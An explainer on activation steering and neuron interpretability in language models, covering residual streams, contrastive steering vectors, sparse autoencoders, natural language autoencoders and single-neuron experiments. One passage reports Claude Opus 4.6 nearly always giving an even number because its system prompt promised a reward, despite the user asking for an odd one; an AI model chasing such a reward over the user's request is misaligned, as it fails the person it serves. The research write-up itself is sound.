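# Steering a language model by activating concepts in its middle layers

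## What happens inside a language model as it writes?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the weights learned in training stay the same. This is roughly comparable to a brain-computer interface that stimulates nerve cells through an electrode.

A device could activate whatever represents "bridge" in a language model's middle layers while the model is writing a soup recipe, and an observer could watch the text that comes out. Building the device is easy because the model is a set of simulated neurons on a computer. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that whoever has the computer can see the neurons, their connections and which of them are active. That person can also overwrite any of those values. The hard part is knowing what represents "bridge". *A Survey on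 the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment from 2024, in which researchers found an internal "Golden Gate Bridge" pattern in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and turned the model's text towards the bridge by strengthening that pattern.

Measurements can show whether switching on the pattern reliably brings bridges into the text, and whether the text is still any good afterwards. The experiment also bears on a popular claim about language models, that patterns in an internal space drive the text while tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, are only its packaging. Even if the method works, that may not show that the model understands what a bridge is. These questions all depend on what the model computes between one word and the next.

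### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, is tiny by today's standards, but it has the same main parts as its successors, and its sizes are easy to remember. Suppose it has to continue the text "The ferry passed under the".

A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is split into several. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). For each token, the model has learned a list of 768 numbers, called the token's input embedding, which it looks up whenever the token appears. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The model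 then keeps one vector of this size, called the residual stream, at every token position and updates it layer by layer.

The model predicts the next token from the last position, the second "the", so that is the position to follow. According to the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. Predictions from that alone would be poor. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) consider a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the input embedding. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". That helps little after "the", which almost anything can follow.

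GPT-2 has twelve layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions through several "heads" that work in parallel. To update a position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, extracts some information from the vector at each, and adds the weighted sum to the current position's vector. One set of weight matrices determines which positions a head reads from, and another determines what it copies. In the example, a head might carry information about boats from "ferry" to the last "the". The feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, then processes each position separately.

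After the last layer comes the unembedding, a fixed matrix that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. It does this by taking a dot product: multiply the final vector, number by number, with a vector belonging to the token, and add up the results. The more the two vectors point the same way, the higher the score. A function called softmax then converts the scores $s_w$ into probabilities:

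$$p_w = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If "bridge" scores two points more than "tunnel", it is about 7.4 times as probable. A program outside the network then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "bridge", it appends that token to the text. The model then looks up the token's input embedding and runs the calculation again at a new position, where the attention heads can also use the vectors at earlier positions. Repeating this loop can produce a whole essay, one token at a time.

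Strictly speaking, embeddings are the vectors at the input, where every "the" starts from the same vector. The vectors in the layers above change with the context, and the space they lie in is called activation space. Popular accounts often place the processing in these layers in "embedding space" instead. *LLMs and Beyond*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, describes input tokens merging beyond the first layer into "continuous semantic flows" and turning into tokens again only at the output. That description concerns vectors in activation space. The mix-up is understandable, because both spaces have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and many specialists use "embedding" for both kinds of vector. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because the vector at a token's position often seems to hold information about other tokens.

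### What a neuron adds

A neuron in a language model is a far simpler thing than a nerve cell. It is one hidden unit in a feed-forward block, and it produces a single number, its activation. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer and so 36,864 in all. Each has a fixed input vector $k_i$ and a fixed output vector $v_i$, both as long as the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the current stream $x$ and passes the result through a function $f$ that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. What comes out is the activation. The block then multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds everything up:

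$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

So a neuron always adds the same output vector to the stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the text. We can sometimes guess what the vector contributes by applying the unembedding directly to it, as if no further layers followed. When Geva and colleagues did this to GPT-2, the tokens with the highest scores for one neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The direct effect of a neuron with activation $m$ and output vector $v$ is to multiply the weight of token $w$ by $e^{\,m\,(e_w \cdot v)}$, where $e_w$ is the token's vector in the unembedding. Softmax then rescales the weights so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula leaves out how later layers respond.

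Newer models have complicated the arithmetic. Their neurons have two input vectors, and the activation is the product of two numbers, one from each. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, give the contribution of a single one as

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

where Swish is a smooth function much like $f$ above. It is still one number times a fixed output vector, but the number can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector. One of their examples is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an openly released model, whose output vector lies close to the unembedding vector for "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate is positive and its other input negative, so that it pushes the stream away from "again". The cases that visibly have to do with the word, such as the position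 after "once" in "once again", mostly turn up when both inputs are negative and the product is therefore positive, which happens 17.34% of the time. A device that "switches on" this neuron would need to specify a sign as well as a size, and the sign that the neuron most often has would make the word less likely.

### What becomes of a vector added halfway

The device acts in the middle of the network, yet the text comes out at the end. What it does in the middle can survive because a transformer's layers add to the residual stream and do not replace it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in two lines. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes, then

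$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_L = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_\ell$$

The final vector is the input embedding plus the contribution $\Delta h_\ell$ of every layer. A vector $v$ that the device adds after layer 6 becomes one more term in this sum. Layers 7 to 12 and the unembedding all receive it as part of their input, without any layer having to copy it forward.

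A later layer can still cancel what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so they write roughly the negative of what they read, and suspected that these neurons free up space in the stream. The stream is crowded because a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model of fifty layers, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to it.

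That the vector persists does not make its effect predictable. After the device has acted at layer $q$, every later layer computes from an altered input, so the final vector becomes

$$h'_L = h_L + v + \sum_{\ell > q} (\Delta h'_\ell - \Delta h_\ell)$$

The experimenter knows $v$ in advance. The last sum is the later layers' reaction to it, which no simple rule predicts, because neurons respond non-linearly and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Attention spreads the reaction further, because heads at later positions can also read the altered vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that the transformer's design doesn't guarantee that adding a vector will do anything sensible, and that steering has to be judged by its results. That seems right, since the additive design gives the added vector a route to the output, but only experiments can show how the text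 changes.

Some models of 2026 also depart from the single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, with learned mixing between them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most methods for studying a model's insides are designed for one stream and do not carry over directly. Other models change how layers use earlier outputs. According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), what layer 3 of an ordinary transformer computed is still in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot pick it out. To fix this, each layer can take a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes afresh for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model built this way, which uses plain addition only within blocks of four ordinary layers. In such a model, an added vector would reach a much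 later layer only to the extent that the later layer gives weight to the block where the vector was added.

### Where a concept could sit

In the simplest case, the thought experiment's "whatever stands for 'bridge'" is one neuron, and the device sets its activation high. It might also be a set of neurons, perhaps a few dozen, which the device turns up together. Or it could be a direction, meaning a pattern across all the neurons of a layer, or across all 768 numbers of the residual stream, in which no single number means much by itself. The device would then add a vector along that direction, multiplied by some strength.

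All three interventions affect the later layers in the same way, by adding a vector to the stream. Turning up one neuron adds a multiple of its output vector, and turning up forty adds a weighted sum of forty output vectors, which is also a single vector. With 3,072 neurons writing into 768 dimensions, some combination of neurons can in general produce any vector. The difference is in how the model stores the concept, which matters for the device because it determines where to look and what else gets disturbed. For example, if a neuron active for bridges is also active for card games and dentistry, turning it up turns up all three concepts.

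According to *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, it is naive to expect one neuron per concept, because a concept usually spreads over many activations and a neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) disputes how far this goes, arguing that neurons are much more readable than the field had assumed. There is at least a reason to look for meaning in individual neurons: the function $f$ acts on each one separately, which makes the neurons special directions in the space of a layer's activations. The individual numbers of the residual stream are not special in this way. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything.

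Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Because the directions overlap, an active concept makes others appear slightly active too. This interference stays tolerable if only a few concepts are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, with some overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*,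 considered a layer that has to store $m$ concepts, with at most $k$ active at once, so that a simple weighted sum of the neurons can recover each one to within a small error. They proved that a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, so for a fixed $k$ the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Their theorem describes what a layer could store, but not how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

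The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts are directions, that a longer component along a direction means more of the concept, and that concepts combine by addition. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, the activations for a text $t$ are

$$f(t) = \sum_i z_i(t)\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $z_i(t)$ is how much of it the text contains. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The 2022 paper on toy models defined a representation as linear if its features correspond to directions. One of its authors, Chris Olah, later found that this ran two claims together, and separated them in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024): that each concept has only one dimension, and that concepts add up and scale as the formula requires. Olah thought the second claim by far the more important. On that reading, the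 days of the week could occupy a continuous curve of directions, with midnight on Tuesday somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday, and still count as linear.

Researchers also differ on how much the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has published counterexamples. They also describe an intervention version, in which adding a vector changes the concept. The bridge device depends on this version. If it holds for "bridge" and someone has found $a_{\text{bridge}}$, then adding $\alpha\, a_{\text{bridge}}$ to the activations raises $z_{\text{bridge}}$ by $\alpha$ and leaves every other term of the sum unchanged.

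## How is a concept found inside a model and turned up?

Researchers have several ways to find a direction for a concept such as "bridge", and these need very different amounts of data.

The rest of the recipe is always much the same. The experimenter takes a vector $v$ for the concept, as long as the residual stream, and chooses a layer, some token positions and a steering strength $\alpha$. The model runs normally up to that layer. At each chosen position, a few lines of code then replace the activation $h$ with

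$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and the later layers continue from the altered value.

Experiments differ in which token positions they change. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, changes every position. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector only while the model writes its answer. Other experiments change only one position.

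Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, search for both with a limit of 50 trials. In each trial the steered model writes 100 answers and a second model grades them. For "Golden Gate centric", one of their twenty concepts, the best setting they found was layer 34 with a strength of 4.75 in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, and layer 24 with a strength of 3.5 in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Strengths are hard to compare between papers because $\alpha$ multiplies a vector that some researchers first rescale to length one and others leave as it is.

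### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers per token instead of thousands. Two texts about bridges give the activations (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). Two texts about other things give (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The averages of the two groups are (1.5, 1.5, 3) and (1.5, 1.5, 0), and their difference is (0, 0, 3). Dividing this difference by its length, 3, gives the unit direction $v = (0, 0, 1)$.

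The model is now writing about something else, and its activation is $h = (2, 1, 0)$. Its vocabulary has two words, with the unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.5, 1) for "bridge". The dot products give "dog" a score of 2 and "bridge" a score of 0.5, so the chance of "bridge" is

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{2} + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.18$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the activation becomes (2, 1, 3). The score of "dog" is still 2, but "bridge" now has 3.5:

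$$\frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{2} + e^{3.5}} \approx 0.82$$

Each unit of strength adds one point to the score of "bridge" and leaves the score of "dog" unchanged. A strength of 1 would give "bridge" a probability of 38%, and a strength of 10 would make it almost certain.

The toy example adds $v$ to the final vector, just before the unembedding, whereas a real experiment adds it partway through the network, where it affects every later layer. The direction for bridges at layer 20 need not resemble the unembedding vector for the word "bridge". Adding it could produce the word itself, a change of subject to San Francisco, or gibberish if the strength is too high. The toy data are also unrealistically clean, since the two groups of texts differ only in the third number.

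### Directions from contrasting prompts

The simplest way to get a real $v$ needs two short prompts and no training. In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, ran GPT-2-XL on a prompt $p_+$ with the property they wanted and on a prompt $p_-$ without it, and subtracted the activations at one layer:

$$v = h_\ell(p_+) - h_\ell(p_-)$$

One of their pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They padded the shorter prompt so that the tokens lined up, which gave one difference vector per position. They multiplied these vectors by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and added them to the model's activations as it processed an unrelated prompt, "I went up to my friend and said". In the model's continuation, the speaker told the friend about an episode of a show called "Wedding Season".

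The subtraction does not remove the topic of weddings, even though the word "weddings" is in both prompts. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works on something above the level of single tokens. They also found that adding the activations of $p_+$ alone worked less well. Those activations contain everything about the prompt, including its grammar and length, and subtracting the second prompt's activations is meant to remove what the two have in common.

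The two activations in a single pair may still differ in more than the concept. In the toy example, subtracting (1, 2, 0) from (2, 1, 3) gives (1, −1, 3). Adding that to $h$ gives (3, 0, 3), which scores "dog" and "bridge" equally, so the chance of "bridge" reaches only 50%. Averaging over all four activations avoided this problem because the accidental differences cancelled.

Contrastive activation addition therefore averages over many pairs. For $N$ pairs of inputs, with $x_j^+$ showing the concept and $x_j^-$ not showing it,

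$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_j^+) - h_\ell(x_j^-)\right]$$

The average difference in activations between paired texts equals the difference between the two groups' average activations, so the texts do not strictly have to come in pairs. Early versions used handwritten prompts or multiple-choice questions with the answer filled in. In the newer procedure that Robertson and colleagues follow, someone writes a short definition of the concept, and a language model turns it into five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions. Each combination of a prompt pair and a question yields one difference per layer, for a total of 500 at each layer. Wu and colleagues use 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive half for less than a cent in total. The negative half consists of ordinary answers from the model they want to steer,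 so their difference of means can also pick up whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's prose from that model's.

More data doesn't remove every problem. For the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 3 27B, Robertson and colleagues found a few differences about ten times as long as the rest, which dominated the average. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging raised the steering score by 6.5 points out of 100. A harder problem is that the direction changes with the question, so a single average is a compromise between different directions. Across their twenty concepts and three models, the question accounted for about 42% of the variation in direction.

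### Before or after the word appears

A text about bridges has dozens of tokens, each with its own activation vector, and the formulas above don't specify how to get the single vector $h_\ell(x)$ from them. Two common choices are to use the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, or to average the vectors over all the tokens of the answer.

In the toy example, it can matter a lot whether the difference is taken at one position or averaged over the answer. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the third number is 3 only at the position where the model is about to write "bridge". Suppose also that the bridge texts have a slightly different tone, which adds 0.75 to the first number at every position. The difference is (0.75, 0, 3) at the position before "bridge", but its average over the answer is (0.75, 0, 0.75), because the concept is present at only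 one of the four positions and the tone is present at all of them. After both vectors are scaled to length one, a strength of 3 raises the probability of "bridge" to 66% with the first vector. With the second, it stays at 18%, because "dog" gains exactly as much as "bridge".

Ye and colleagues tested the choice on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included making the model mention an everyday thing such as a cat or coffee, and making it answer in a certain style. They kept the steering formula the same and varied only the text that the model read and the positions from which they took the activations. These are the average success rates, at the best layer and strength for each choice:

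| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The bare answers gave the weakest vectors, even though they contain the concept most visibly. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because steering works best with activations from just before the model produces the concept. After the word has appeared, the activations record that it has appeared, which is less useful for producing it again.

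To get closer to that moment, they wrote conversations that break off right before the target word. For "dog", the model reads an instruction to mention dogs and three examples, and then the unfinished sentence "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" also reflects the question about stress and the grammar of the sentence. So they ran the model again on the final question and the unfinished sentence alone, without the instruction and the examples, and subtracted:

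$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(\text{full}_j) - h_\ell(\text{tail}_j)\right]$$

In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate to 86%, from 60% with ordinary negative examples and 29% with none.

Robertson and colleagues instead steer with averages over the answer, which worked better in their tests, and use the last prompt token only to predict which layers are worth trying. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the weak case is an answer cut off from the prompt that produced it. In their experiments, the answer follows a prompt that asks for the concept, and attention heads at every position of the answer can still attend to that prompt. The nearest match in the table is the average over prompt and answer, at 43%, which beat the last prompt token in one of the three models.

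### Directions learned by training

Instead of computing $v$ from averages, one can let an optimiser search for it. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the numbers in $v$, in many small steps, so that texts with the concept become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the aim is

$$\max_{v}\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h + v\right)$$

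Training a steering vector $v$ by backpropagation requires example answers that contain the concept, but no negative examples. It takes more computing than subtracting activations because each training step backpropagates through the layers above $v$. However, it accounts for how those layers process the vector, since it optimizes $v$ for its effect on the model's output text.

A steering vector can also come from a linear probe, which is a detector trained to recognise the concept. The probe takes the dot product of an activation $h$ with a vector $w$ and converts the result to a probability, $\sigma(h \cdot w)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Training uses labelled texts with and without the concept, and adjusts $w$ until the probability is high on tokens from the texts with the concept and low on the others. The experimenter then uses $w$ as the steering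 vector. This may not work, because the probe can rely on any signal that accompanies the concept, including one that has no influence on what the model writes next.

Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. During training, the steering strength is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text. The methods in this benchmark differed greatly in how well they steered.

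### Features from a sparse autoencoder

All the methods so far start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead starts from the activations and produces a large dictionary of directions, which a person can then search for "bridge". The 2024 Golden Gate experiment used an SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

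An SAE is a small network of two layers. The first computes how active each feature is on an activation $x$, and the second rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Training minimises

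$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\;\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\;\right]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which favours representing each activation with few features. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without using fewer features. If superposition is right, this kind of penalty may separate the overlapping concepts again.

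On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Training an SAE requires a lot of text and computing but no labels. People or other models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most. One feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both when it was mentioned in several languages and when it was shown in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Features can also be found by comparing examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that run texts with and without the concept through an SAE and pick the features whose activity differs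 most. In its tests on Gemma 2 2B, the number of features selected ranged from 100 to 1,500.

Once the experimenter has a feature, its direction $d_i$ can serve as $v$ in the steering formula. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do research with SAEs, steers in this way. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature instead, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value $c$. If the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays as it was, the effect is

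$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value $c$ by adding only the difference between $c$ and the feature's current value. In the toy example, with $d = (0, 0, 1)$ and $c = 3$, clamping turns (2, 1, 0) into (2, 1, 3) and leaves (2, 1, 3) unchanged, while plain addition would turn (2, 1, 3) into (2, 1, 6). Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature. When the bridge feature was clamped to ten times its highest observed value on ordinary text, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

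### A neuron's output vector

The model already has a dictionary of directions, the output vectors of its neurons. Turning up neuron $i$ is the same as steering with $v = v_i$. This vector is in the weights, so using it requires no data.

The experimenter still has to know which neuron to turn up. One way to find it is to run the model on a set of texts and see when each neuron is active. A quicker way is to apply the unembedding to each neuron's output vector and read off the top tokens.

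Templeton and colleagues found that most features in their smallest SAE dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet did not closely match any single neuron, so the SAE was not just rediscovering neurons. They compared a random subset of the features with every neuron in the layers below. For 82% of the features tested, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The J-lens gives another dictionary, with a direction for each vocabulary token.

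### Steering from an edited description

A method from May 2026 lets the experimenter specify the change in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, must reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, the English description takes the place of an SAE's list of active features.

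Both start as copies of the model under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. A verbalizer with no preparation writes nonsense, because it has never met a mid-layer activation as an input. The pair therefore first practises on activations matched with summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to them. After that, the training needs only unlabelled text. It minimises

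$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description of $h$, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to the closest reconstructions. The summaries alone let the pair recover 30 to 40% of the variance, and the full training brought this to between 60 and 80%.

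The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain invented details, although the general theme is usually right. They still carry real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the method on the open model Qwen3-8B and asked that model about hidden attributes of a text, such as its author's age group or native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text itself.

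Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the pair to steer. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$. Then they added it at that one token, scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's own length:

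$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the rabbit disappeared and the line mostly ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some verses were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the experimenters replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

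Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may have only promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a vector that made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The set-up was fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers before any steering.

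This kind of steering depends on the reconstructor turning similar edits into similar changes of direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found some of this regularity in word analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". *VERS* (2026) turns edited descriptions into one fixed vector for a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, and adds it at paragraph breaks, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor aren't needed while the model writes. Training them takes the most compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, whereas a difference of means for a single concept needs only a few hundred short texts.

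## Can pushing a single neuron change what a model says?

Pushing a single neuron can change what a model says, at least when the push is strong. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, normally answers "Who are you?" by introducing itself as a large language model from Alibaba. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed hard enough, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, found this example by pushing every neuron in the model, one at a time. A few years earlier, few researchers would have expected much from such an experiment, because single neurons seemed to have no clear meaning.

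### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

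The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Which concepts share a neuron is then nearly arbitrary, so pushing one neuron strengthens an arbitrary mixture of concepts. Many researchers therefore moved to sparse autoencoders. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one way to explain it. A network could give every concept its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions didn't line up with the neurons.

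### The case for going back

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

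For language models, the essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures are single meanings that broadened during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on judgement calls, such as how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

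Earlier work had also put neurons at a disadvantage by comparing sparse autoencoders with the output of the feed-forward block, where the neurons' contributions are already summed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead. They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and found sets about 100 times smaller than with the block's output. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, they needed about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. When they fixed all the others at their average activation, the model preferred the right verb form almost as strongly as before.

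In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a judge model distinguished text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

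Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published the finding that matters most for steering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a prompt about password cracking and on one about the author of a Gospel, so it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it adds "John", for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

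Polysemanticity is less of a problem for the bridge device than it first seems, because pushing a neuron adds its output vector and doesn't reproduce all the texts that make it fire. A neuron that fires for river crossings, card games and dentistry may simply promote the word "bridge", which all three subjects use. Pushing it might make the word more likely without favouring any of its meanings.

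Some of the dispute is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with one meaning, including firing on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron does not fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it may well play a single causal role.

### How many neurons does a token need?

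The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same test to 23 open models to find how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 per token, compared with 14,000 in the smallest. The number also rose with size in the three other families without experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

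The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also excludes the neurons of one expert in each layer, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. That check has not yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

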